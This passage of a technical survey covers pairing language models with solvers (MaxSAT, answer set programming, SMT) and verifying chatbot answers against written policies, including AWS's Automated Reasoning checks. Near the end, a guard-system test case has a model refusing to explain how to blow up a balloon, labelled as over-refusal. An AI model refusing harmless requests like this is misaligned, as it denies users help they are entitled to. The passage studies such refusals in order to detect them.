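Answering in one call and converting the answer to the required format in a second takes longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens, and the conversion can go wrong. When Qwen3-8B converted its solutions to logic puzzles into LaTeX using a grammar without examples, it scored 36 points lower than with free text. A second call also helps less with writing, where the format is harder to separate from the content. Requesting LaTeX lowered the judged quality of essays and other open-ended texts by 4 to 16 points across five models, even after the researchers stripped out the markup. For the model that lost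 the most, converting in a second call reduced the loss from 16.1 points to 6.9.

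## Having a solver compute the answer

Unlike a grammar, a solver can determine whether a refund is due, provided the problem is stated in a formal language. The language model writes that statement, which lists variables, constraints and sometimes an objective, and the solver finds the values, so most of the remaining errors occur in translating the problem into the formal language.

Three systems from 2023 established this division of labour. Logic-LM translated each question into the input language of a suitable solver and passed the solver's error messages back to the model so it could correct faulty formulas. In SatLM, the model wrote a declarative specification, which states what must hold and leaves the steps to a theorem prover. LINC translated premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", and a prover determined whether the conclusion followed.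 Because any single translation could be wrong, LINC took a majority vote over several.

Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* that models can produce ill-formed logical formulas when they write them directly. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 instead have the model write a program that calls a solver, then revise the program based on the solver's output.

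### From a request to a proved optimum

Suppose an aircraft has three free hours at the gate, starting at 9, 10 and 11. Cleaning the cabin and inspecting it take one hour each. The manager wants the cleaning to come before the inspection. If possible, the cleaning should not start at 9 and the inspection should not start at 11. The preference about cleaning matters more.

Let *c* be the hour of the cleaning and *i* the hour of the inspection. A correct translation has one hard rule,

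*c* < *i*,

and a penalty to minimize, which is 3 if *c* = 9 plus 2 if *i* = 11. The manager gave no numbers, so the model has to choose the weights. Here any two weights in the right order lead to the same schedule, but in larger problems the exact values can matter.

Weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) expresses such a problem with yes-or-no variables only. The six variables here include C9, which means that the cleaning is at 9, and I10, which means that the inspection is at 10. Hard clauses give each job exactly one hour and rule out every pair of hours in the wrong order, for example "not both C10 and I10". The two soft clauses are "not C9", with weight 3, and "not I11", with weight 2. The solver must satisfy all the hard clauses and minimize the total weight of broken soft clauses.

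Three schedules obey the hard rule. Cleaning at 9 and inspecting at 10 has a penalty of 3, 9 and 11 has a penalty of 5, and 10 and 11 has a penalty of 2. A solver can prove that the last is optimal without listing them all. Satisfying both preferences would require cleaning no earlier than 10 and inspecting no later than 10, which contradicts *c* < *i*. Every schedule must therefore violate at least one preference, and the smaller penalty is 2. The solver has found a schedule with that penalty, so no other schedule can be better.

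### How a solver proves the wrong answer optimal

Now suppose the model writes *c* ≤ *i*, which means "not after" instead of "before". The solver puts both jobs at 10 and proves that this is optimal, since no penalty can be lower than 0. The proof is valid, but the inspector arrives while the cleaners are still at work. Nothing in the output reveals the mistake, and the lower penalty makes the schedule look better than the correct one.

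| Hard rule as the model wrote it | Schedule proved optimal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *c* < *i* (correct) | Clean at 10, inspect at 11 | 2 |
| *c* ≤ *i* (too loose) | Clean at 10, inspect at 10 | 0 |
| *c* + 2 ≤ *i* (too strict) | Clean at 9, inspect at 11 | 5 |

In the last row, the model takes "before" to mean that an hour must separate the jobs. The resulting schedule obeys the manager's rule but costs 3 more than necessary, which is the same kind of loss that an over-cautious guard causes. A solver proves that a schedule is optimal only for the formalized problem, so its proof rules out loss from poor search but not from poor translation.

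### Translating preferences into MaxSAT

Orvalho and colleagues measured how often language models get such translations right. They wrote 25 problems in each of three families. The tasks were to choose as many points of a network as possible with no two connected (independent set), assign jobs to time slots (scheduling), or find the cheapest collection of sets that includes every required item (set cover). Each problem came in four versions, one without user preferences and three with different preferences, for 300 instances in total.

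Four models answered in five ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, by writing Python without a solver, by writing Python that built a MaxSAT problem, and by planning the variables and constraints before writing the MaxSAT program. The MaxSAT programs called RC2, a solver that derives optima from contradictions much as in the cabin example. If a program crashed or broke the output format, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. It got no feedback on whether its answer was right. An answer counted as correct only if it satisfied every hard constraint of a reference encoding and matched the best possible penalty.

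The table gives the percentage of accepted answers for plain Python, MaxSAT and MaxSAT with a plan, in that order.

| Model | Independent set | Scheduling | Set cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 36 / 56 | 14 / 44 / 59 | 46 / 79 / 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 / 32 / 51 | 9 / 41 / 56 | 45 / 76 / 82 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 5 / 18 / 24 | 3 / 9 / 8 | 41 / 62 / 45 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 6 / 15 / 20 | 0 / 22 / 4 | 25 / 49 / 29 |

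The models never solved the independent-set or scheduling problems when they answered directly. The solver helped every model, but planning consistently helped only the two stronger ones. The weaker models often lost accuracy with a plan, probably because they couldn't turn it into working code.

Preferences caused most of the remaining failures. With a plan and no preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96% to 100% of the problems in each family. With preferences, its success rate fell to between 36% and 88%, depending on the family and version. RC2 is exact, so these failures come from the encodings or the limits on time and attempts. The three families are textbook problems, and a manager's request may be harder to encode.

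The paper's introductory example shows how easily a requirement can be missed. Six jobs share one machine, some must run before others, and each has a preferred deadline. Without a solver, GPT-5.5 scheduled one job before another that had to come first. Its MaxSAT program produced a schedule with the lowest possible penalty. But the task also required the earliest of the equally good schedules, and every job in the printed solution could start one slot sooner without increasing the penalty. Checking the hard constraints and the penalty does not detect this.

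### Rules with exceptions

Many policies consist of a general rule and a list of exceptions. Answer set programming (ASP) has a construct for this, called default negation:

`refundable(T) :- ticket(T), not basic_fare(T).`

A ticket is refundable unless the program can derive that it has a basic fare. If someone later adds the fact that ticket 7 has a basic fare, the program can no longer derive that ticket 7 is refundable. Logics that allow this are called nonmonotonic. In ordinary logic, and in SMT solvers, adding facts never removes a conclusion.

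ASP can also express choices and penalties, so the cabin problem takes six lines:

```
hour(9..11).
1 { clean(T) : hour(T) } 1.
1 { inspect(T) : hour(T) } 1.
:- clean(T), inspect(U), U <= T.
:~ clean(9). [3]
:~ inspect(11). [2]
```

The second and third lines choose exactly one hour for each job. The fourth forbids an inspection at or before the hour of cleaning, and the last two set the penalties. Deleting the equals sign in the fourth line allows both jobs at 10, the same error as before.

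Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had language models write answer set programs (ASP) and run them in the solver clingo. After each run, the model either accepted the result or revised the program. Across five models from 2025 and a mix of puzzles, planning tasks and default reasoning, average accuracy rose from 51.3% without the solver to 78.0% with it. On the largest logic-grid puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, while it generated about the same number of tokens.

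The choice of formal language also affects accuracy. With no reference guide for either language, the same models scored 72.2% on the hardest grid puzzles when they wrote SMT constraints, against 56.2% with ASP. On questions about which conclusions follow from default rules in every case, ASP scored 92.9% and SMT 35.8%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5% of these questions. ASP treats a statement as false if nothing supports it, whereas SMT leaves it open unless the author adds that the listed exceptions are the only ones, which the models apparently didn't do.

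### What solver feedback can repair

Ishay and Lee also classified the errors the four reasoning models made on the grid puzzles and a set of Sudoku variants. Revision cut the number of programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18, but the number that ran and returned a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because fixing the syntax exposed other faults. Clingo can report malformed lines, but it can't detect that a valid program describes the wrong problem. The model has to detect such errors itself and often fails to. Between 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 37% (DeepSeek-V3) of the results the models accepted were wrong.

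Agents that can also test their programs have done better. In *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 128 problems in every run, without access to the programs that checked its answers. In one run on a variant of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver failed to finish, so the agent tested its rules on versions with one to three disks before returning to four. That run took 20 rounds of code and 574 seconds, while another run on the same puzzle reached an equally short solution in 6 rounds and 101 seconds.

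A similar agent solved all 101 problems of another benchmark, CP-Bench, where the best fixed sequence of steps solved about 70%, according to Szeider's tutorial. Both perfect scores depend on problems that had been cleaned up in ways ordinary requests are not. For CP-Bench, Szeider first clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions and corrected 19 reference models. The ASP-Bench problems were developed with help from the same language model that the agent used, and Szeider adjusted them so a solver could finish within 20 seconds.

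Solver feedback can also improve the model itself. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses an ASP solver to select training examples by testing whether each generated statement runs and leaves the expected number of solutions.

For a fixed policy, people can write the rules once and leave the model to extract only the facts. *LLMASP* (Grillo, 2025) takes this approach and uses a grammar to force the extracted facts into the right form. The model can then get only the facts wrong. With JSON output and a problem description in the prompt, extraction accuracy ranged from 45% for a scheduling problem to 100% for a knight's tour of a chessboard.

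### The heuristic trap

Solvers can be slow, so Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested whether it helps to ask the model for a clever search method as well as a correct translation. Three models wrote programs for 100 scheduling, packing, routing and similar problems, and each program had to work for any instance of its problem. The models wrote plain Python with no solver, Python that called the constraint solver CP-SAT, or MiniZinc code that was run with the same solver. One prompt asked only for a correct program, and another also asked for techniques to speed up the search.

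The models had up to four rounds to fix programs that crashed or ran too slowly. The programs then had 256 seconds for each of 2,565 instances. "Reliable" in the table is the percentage of returned answers that were correct. The arrows show the change from the plain prompt to the efficiency prompt.

| Model | Method | Correct, % of all instances | Reliable, % of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
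| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 29.1 → 29.5 | 60.9 → 51.9 |
| | Python with solver | 43.9 → 36.5 | 83.9 → 67.8 |
| | MiniZinc with solver | 30.0 → 26.9 | 88.8 → 83.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 63.4 → 63.0 | 81.2 → 80.7 |
| | Python with solver | 70.2 → 71.1 | 89.3 → 88.7 |
| | MiniZinc with solver | 52.2 → 54.1 | 92.4 → 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 60.6 → 64.0 | 85.6 → 84.1 |
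| | Python with solver | 71.6 → 72.2 | 87.8 → 88.7 |
| | MiniZinc with solver | 54.4 → 50.8 | 92.5 → 89.1 |

Python with the solver gave the most correct answers for every language model. MiniZinc gave fewer despite using the same solver, most likely because the language models are less proficient in it. Its answers were usually more reliable, since it rejects many badly formed constraint models before they run. Plain Python was the least reliable because the language model also had to write the search. When one GPT-5.3-Codex program for packing squares ran out of its search budget, it returned a layout with every square stacked in the same corner.

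Wang and colleagues use "heuristic trap" for cases where a model, in trying to speed up the search, can add an unproven limit, replace a complete search with an approximate one, or add many redundant constraints. In a problem about printing templates, GPT-5.3-Codex added an upper bound that seemed plausible but excluded the true optimum on some instances, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 43%. A rewritten rule can also be correct but slow. In a chessboard tour problem, one new formulation ran out of time at instance 38, while the original solved instances up to number 52 in at most 14 seconds each.

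The efficiency prompt gave a median speed-up of only 1.03 to 1.12 times, and with both Python methods, 40% to 63% of the instances solved under both prompts ran slower under it. The harm is clear only for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose solver-backed Python lost 7.4 points of correctness. For the two stronger models, no result in the table changed by more than 3.6 points, and several improved. Asking these two models for efficiency gained little, but "trap" is too strong a name for that finding.

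### Where the translations went wrong

Even under the plain prompt, at least a tenth of the answers from Python with the solver were wrong. Wang and colleagues examined the twelve problems responsible for most of the answers that broke the reference rules. They traced all 750 such answers to translation:

- In 38% of cases the model had left out one or more constraints, usually from a long description.
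- In 36% it had guessed wrong about the output format, for example how to mark a patient without a match in a kidney exchange.
- In 16% it had recognized a familiar problem and applied the usual rules. Two models made a shopper visit every city, as in the travelling-salesman problem, although the description allowed skipping some.
- In 10% it had misread a special value, such as taking a fuel cost of 0 to mean that no road existed.

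Some of the answers counted as format errors may have been reasonable readings of an unclear description, since all three models marked unmatched patients in the same way and the checker rejected it. The omitted constraints are more worrying because the remaining constraints are consistent, so the solver reports an optimum and the model gets no error message that would prompt it to look again.

### Documents that are only partly logical

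A content policy may ban posts that are "hateful", which no solver can evaluate. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, present Logitext, a system that leaves such clauses in ordinary language and formalizes only the logic that connects them. In one of their policies, a message is disruptive if it addresses a group (C1), targets the group by a trait such as ethnicity or gender (C2), and involves bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocide (C5). A person annotates the document to give

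disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5).

To classify a message, a language model judges each clause and the SMT solver Z3 combines the verdicts. Logitext can also run in reverse and write test messages for a moderation system:

1. Z3 picks truth values for the clauses that satisfy the formula.
2. The language model writes a message to match them.
3. The language model judges the message clause by clause, and revises it if any verdict differs from the target.
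4. If no message matches after a fixed number of rounds, Z3 excludes that combination and picks another.

Seven combinations of the five clauses make a message disruptive, and the number grows quickly in policies with 20 clauses or more. GPT-5 on its own missed over 99% of the combinations that Z3 could list, so the solver helps a lot when the aim is to cover every case.

The guarantee covers only the logic, since each verdict is a language model's judgement. An "unsatisfiable" result is also weaker than usual, because it may mean either that no truth values satisfy the formula, which Z3 can prove, or only that the language model failed to write a suitable message for any that do.

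In classification, Logitext beat prompting with a few examples on four of five legal tasks, with 100 cases each, but scored 33% against 72% on the fifth. It also did better on three of five general instruction tasks. Some errors occurred when the model misjudged a clause but would have reached the right verdict by reading the whole text. Others occurred because the annotator had marked a list of examples as a list of requirements. In a separate test with a small model, most messages had at least one misjudged clause, but many of these errors didn't change the outcome, such as wrongly calling a message violent when it already counted as biased. The model tended to misjudge the same clauses each time, so rewording them might help.

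### Solver time as problems grow

Ten jobs can run in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Solvers rule out most orders without examining them, but their running time can still grow exponentially on problems of this kind. Wang and colleagues started with 4,577 instances and dropped the 44% that the reference solver couldn't validate within 256 seconds. Even on the rest, GPT-5.3-Codex's solver-backed Python returned no usable answer for 21% of instances under the plain prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.2's for 48%. Most of these failures were timeouts.

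Szeider describes a safer way to use a language model to speed up the search. StreamLLM uses the model to generate streamliners, which are extra constraints that narrow the search and may exclude valid solutions. It tests each one on about 15 small instances for roughly ten minutes in total and keeps the best three. These run in parallel with the original problem, so a bad streamliner wastes computing time but can't lose a solution. On a problem about scheduling golfers into groups, one streamliner led to a solution in three minutes for instances that were still unsolved after ten hours without it.

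A solution found this way is valid for the original problem, because it satisfies all the original constraints and one more. A proof of optimality, however, applies only to the narrowed problem. If a streamliner fixed the cabin cleaning at 9, the solver would prove that 3 is the lowest possible penalty, although the original problem allows 2.

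## Checking finished answers against a written policy

Most people who ask a chatbot about a refund want a reply in ordinary prose. A grammar can't ensure that such a reply is correct, and a solver can't process it directly. A checker can translate the finished reply into logic and test it against the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold such a checker, called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), since August 2025. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how ARc works and how often it errs.

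### From a document to a set of rules

ARc formalizes each policy document once, before any customer asks a question. A language model reads the document in short passages, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes variables and SMT rules for them. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error message and tries again. The program then merges variables from different passages that mean nearly the same thing and collects all the rules in one policy model. For a park that charges 75% of the regular price in the low season, one rule is

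`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

where the arrow means "if … then".

Each variable also has a description in plain English, which a model later uses to translate answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a variable for an employee's months of service. If its description reads only "how long the employee has worked", the model may not translate "2 years" correctly. A better description includes an instruction to convert years into months.

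The rules may still not match the document, so ARc offers several ways to check them. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. A person can read the rules in SMT notation or as English sentences generated from fixed templates, which avoids further model errors. People can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate test cases from the rules. Solver-generated cases involve no translation of prose, so an unexpected verdict must come from the rules.

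Reading every rule is the most thorough method, but it is slow for long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes a rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours.

### Translating the answer

When the chatbot replies, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise `totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50` and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so differences in wording don't matter. For a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*,

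confidence = (translations that imply "if *P* then *C*" without contradicting *P*) / (all translations).

If two models write the conclusion as "entry allowed" and the third as "entry not allowed", the first version has a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default ARc requires 3/3, so a single differing translation prevents approval. Translations that pass this test go to the solver, which compares them with the policy's rules.

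| Verdict | When ARc returns it | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply the opposite | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion fits the rules but doesn't follow from them | Add the missing condition or ask the customer |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | Look for a contradiction in the question or the policy |
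| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Improve the variable descriptions or ask the customer |
| No translation | The policy has no variables for some of the text | Add variables, or filter out off-topic text |
| Too complex | The text exceeds a processing limit | Shorten the text or split the policy |

ARc tests for "Impossible" before "Valid" because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. If it tested for "Valid" first, any answer to a contradictory question would pass.

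A "Valid" verdict covers only the claims that ARc translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass. ARc should list the untranslated words, but someone has to check the list.

ARc also doesn't block answers itself. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that it returns findings for the customer's application to act on. It therefore works as a guard only if the application withholds every answer that isn't "Valid". *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that checks a model's output against a programmer's conditions and prompts the model to repair any failure. If the repair also fails, the layer can return the unverified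 output. This keeps the application running, but users can't assume that the output they receive met the conditions.

### A senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate ARc with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their admission in credits, which are worth $1 each and are sold in packs of five at $0.60 per credit. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

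A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

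A visitor who buys 15 credits gets in with six cents to spare. The chatbot's answer is right for someone who uses no credits, but it doesn't follow from the policy, so ARc returns "Satisfiable" with one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the answer, both called it valid. They calculated $35.75 correctly but dismissed credits because credits reduce the discount, without working out the total with credits included.

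The verdict depends on how the formalization interprets "final expense", a term only the park can clarify. In ARc's explanation, the tax applies to what the visitor spends. If the park taxes the admission price instead, the tax on $38.125 is $3.81, the total with credits is $35.94, and the chatbot's "no" is correct.

### Soundness, precision and recall

To measure how reliable the verdicts are, An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They made faulty answers by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting test, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct items and 186 that a checker should not approve, including 14 questions the documents can't answer. No one had vetted the rules before each checker judged all 563 items three times, which gave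 1,689 decisions per checker, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on the rest.

An and colleagues use "soundness" for a rate, not for the all-or-nothing property of a sound guard:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

A checker that approves nothing scores 100% on this measure, and one that approves everything scores 67.0%, because two thirds of the test answers are correct. Readers therefore need recall and precision to interpret the score. Precision is the share of approvals that are right, so 1 minus precision is the share of "Valid" verdicts that are wrong. The last column of the table gives that share, calculated from the published counts.

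| Checker | Soundness | Recall | Wrong "Valid" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 of 205 (6.8%) |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 97.9% | 35.4% | 35 of 435 (8.0%) |
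| The same judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 33 of 243 (13.6%) |

Only ARc and LINC reached An and colleagues' target of 99% soundness. LINC made one wrong approval, but it failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. ARc failed to formalize 5 and Logic-LM 1,149.

About one in 18 of ARc's "Valid" verdicts was wrong, far more than its 99.4% soundness seems to suggest. A single judge with extended thinking was wrong in about one in 14 of its approvals, but it approved nearly four times as many correct answers. ARc's clear advantage is that it approved only 10 faulty answers, while the judge approved 49. Its advantage in precision is small, and with so few wrong approvals, some of it may be chance.

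Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones, or nearly nine for each wrong one. Even with one translation, ARc rejected 814 of the 1,131 correct answers. These answers comply with the policy, so the whole loss comes from enforcement, most of it before the translations are compared.

An and colleagues chose soundness over precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. But this likelihood depends heavily on the chatbot, since one that is right 99 times in 100 reaches 99% soundness without a checker.

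Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose only 5% of its answers are faulty, instead of the 33% in the test, and ARc's error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 answers, ARc would approve about 1,420 correct ones and 9 faulty ones, so only 0.6% of its "Valid" verdicts would be wrong. It would also withhold about 8,080 correct answers.

AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it launched ARc, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and used nearly the same words the following June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Most readers would take this to mean recall, which was 14.9% in the test. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%, while a checker that approved everything would have scored 67.0%. Soundness is the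 measure that does exceed 99%. "Up to" allows for better results on another test, but neither announcement identifies one.

The announcements also use the phrase "provable assurance". This describes the solver's step, which is mathematically sound, but AWS's documentation says the translation step may contain errors.

### Why strict logic rejects reasonable answers

Some rejections may be defensible, because people accept inferences that don't strictly follow. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 400 examples from real non-disclosure agreements by whether a clause implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Under strict logic, 71 examples that earlier annotators had marked as implied became neutral. In one of them, the clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The earlier annotators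 marked this as implying that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. That follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't say that it does.

They then compared five language models with and without the solver Z3. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the examples directly, it wrongly reported an implication in 20.3% of cases. When it translated the text and Z3 determined the classification, that rate fell to 3.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. The solver also reduced false implications for the other four models, but their overall accuracy fell, partly because many statements that did follow were classified as neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, dropped from 68.4% to 45.3%.

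This repeats the pattern in ARc's test, with different documents and researchers outside AWS. A solver uses only the assumptions that are written down. That prevents many errors, but for the system to be usable, someone must decide which unwritten assumptions the policy relies on.

### What happens to a rejected answer

An and colleagues argue that low recall leads to more deferrals, not more failures. The application can send ARc's findings back to the chatbot for a rewrite or pass the question to an employee. They tested rewriting on customer-facing policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. The share of "Valid" answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

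Most of this gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, because the chatbot can see from the two scenarios which condition it left out. In the park example, it could reply that $35.40 isn't enough without credits, which follows from the policy. Within five rounds, rewriting turned 83% of "Invalid" answers and 69% of "Satisfiable" ones into "Valid" ones. It worked for only 25% of the ambiguous translations and for none of the "Impossible" cases, where the fault is often in the rules and can't be fixed by rewording the answer.

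The 46% is based on ARc's own verdicts, not on human confirmation. Rewriting an answer until a checker approves it also gives a faulty answer several chances to be approved. In the main test, ARc approved 1.8% of faulty answers. If an answer stayed faulty through every rewrite and each attempt had the same independent chance of approval, about one in six such answers would be approved within ten attempts.

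On ConditionalQA-logic, with unvetted rules, ten rounds of rewriting raised ARc's approval rate from 10.5% to 23.6% and a single language-model judge's from 42.0% to 99.8%. After the last round, the judge approved answers to all 14 of the questions that the documents can't answer, while ARc approved an answer to one. A strict checker is therefore more useful in a rewriting loop than its one-shot precision suggests, because a lenient one ends up approving nearly everything.

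One check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because of the three translations. ARc can't start until the reply is complete, so the application can't display checked text word by word. A reply that needs three rewrites goes through four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in all, plus the time to write each version.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues formalized the airline Ryanair's customer-service policy twice, once automatically and once with a person revising the result, to find out how much expert work on the rules helps. They tested both versions on 62 statements and question-answer pairs, 44 of which were correct.

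| | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Recall | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 25.0% | 96.8% |
| With vetting | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 45.5% | 100% |

Vetting improved both measures at once, which a stricter or looser threshold can't do, but over half of the correct answers still failed. The sample is small, so zero wrong approvals out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The person doing the vetting had already run some of the tests, though about a third were held back.

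The work took several person-hours, much of it on exceptions. Early in the document, the airline says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions appear later, including one for people the airline refused to board. The automatic version had turned these into two unconditional rules:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))
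(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)
```

If an airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then departs, the passenger meets both conditions, so the rules make that passenger both eligible and ineligible. ARc returned "Impossible" and cited the two rules. In SMT, unlike in answer set programming, someone has to write each exception into the general rule.

Other problems needed a decision from the airline. The policy offers a refund when departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. It also covers a death before the day of travel without saying what happens if the death occurs on the day itself.

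AWS automated part of this work in June 2026 (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One workflow looks for changes that make the policy pass the customer's tests. Another rewrites variable descriptions and types that often lead to ambiguous translations. These workflows should save hours of editing, but rules adjusted to pass a set of tests can still be wrong in cases the tests leave out. A program also can't determine what the airline intended about the five-hour delay.

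### When the translations agree and are wrong

All three of ARc's translations use the same policy model, so comparing them can't expose a mistake in the rules. It also won't reveal a mistranslated answer if the translating models all make the same error.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agreement detects bad translations. Of the 950 translations collected for 197 problems, 260 ran without errors and gave the expected solver verdict but didn't match the meaning of a reference translation. Writing "less than" instead of "greater than", for example, changes what a constraint means but may leave the set of constraints satisfiable. Each detector was scored by the chance that it ranks a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

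The solver's verdict alone scored 0.500, as it must when both kinds give the same verdict. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863. A language model that Singh and colleagues trained on translations labelled by a solver scored 0.961 and needed only the original problem and one translation. Agreement is thus useful evidence, which fits the drop in ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but a detector trained for the purpose can do better.

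Another check translates the formula back into English, formalizes that English again, and has a solver compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed, as measured by a separate language model. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, since both formulas can contain the same misreading. Singh and colleagues found back-translation less useful. It scored 0.578 on their test, barely better than guessing.

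Voting can also select the wrong formalization of a rule. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every method in a web service's configuration must have logging turned on. A language model formalized the rule ten times. The most common version, with four votes, meant "if there are any methods, all of them have logging", which a configuration with no methods satisfies. The next most common, with three votes, also required at least one method. AWS treats a configuration without logging as a violation, so the version with the most votes would have let violations through.

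A rule that a guard will enforce is safer too strict than too loose, so Acar and Goldweber use a solver to order the candidate formulas from strictest to weakest. Starting from the strictest, they ask a language model whether the extra cases that the next formula admits still comply with the rule. The search stops as soon as the model's answer isn't a clear yes. A wrong "no" therefore makes the guard block some permitted cases, but it doesn't admit violations as a wrong "yes" can.

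The test used 20 AWS security properties on which the model's translations had disagreed. A human expert judged the selected formulas after deploying compliant and non-compliant configurations to see how AWS treated them. Majority vote chose a formula that was too weak in 5 cases, and a model that picked the most consistent candidate did so in 2. The stepwise method never chose a formula that was too weak, and its choice matched the expert's version in 18 cases. When the same language model judged each formula as a whole, without the ordering, it approved one that was too weak in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in 6.

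In a check of 152 further statements, the method selected a formula that was too weak at least 3 times. It also assumes that the strictest candidate is strict enough. Even so, the comparison suggests that asking a language model small questions about the difference between two formulas is safer than asking it large questions about a whole formula.

### Rules over uncertain facts

ARc withholds approval when its translations disagree. It would do so too often for many safety policies, because the facts they depend on are matters of judgement, such as whether a request is harmful. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that attaches a probability to each fact and uses these probabilities when it applies the rules. The system uses ProbLog, a version of the logic language Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. Probabilistic logic shields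 apply the same idea to trained controllers.

PL-Guard first lets a language model answer the user. For each fact in the policy, a second call to a language model asks whether the fact is true of the request and the answer. PL-Guard doesn't read a written verdict. It takes the probabilities that the model gives to the next tokens "True" and "False" and rescales them:

*p* = *q*(True) / [*q*(True) + *q*(False)].

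If "True" has a probability of 0.52, "False" has 0.08 and other tokens share the rest, then *p* is 0.52/0.60, or 0.867.

In one of the test cases, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the model refuses. The relevant rule combines two facts:

`over_refusal :- benign_context, response_refuses.`

The language model gave "the response refuses" a probability of 0.867 and "the context is benign" 0.621. ProbLog treats the facts as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the conclusion holds. Here only one of the four combinations qualifies, the one where both facts are true, so

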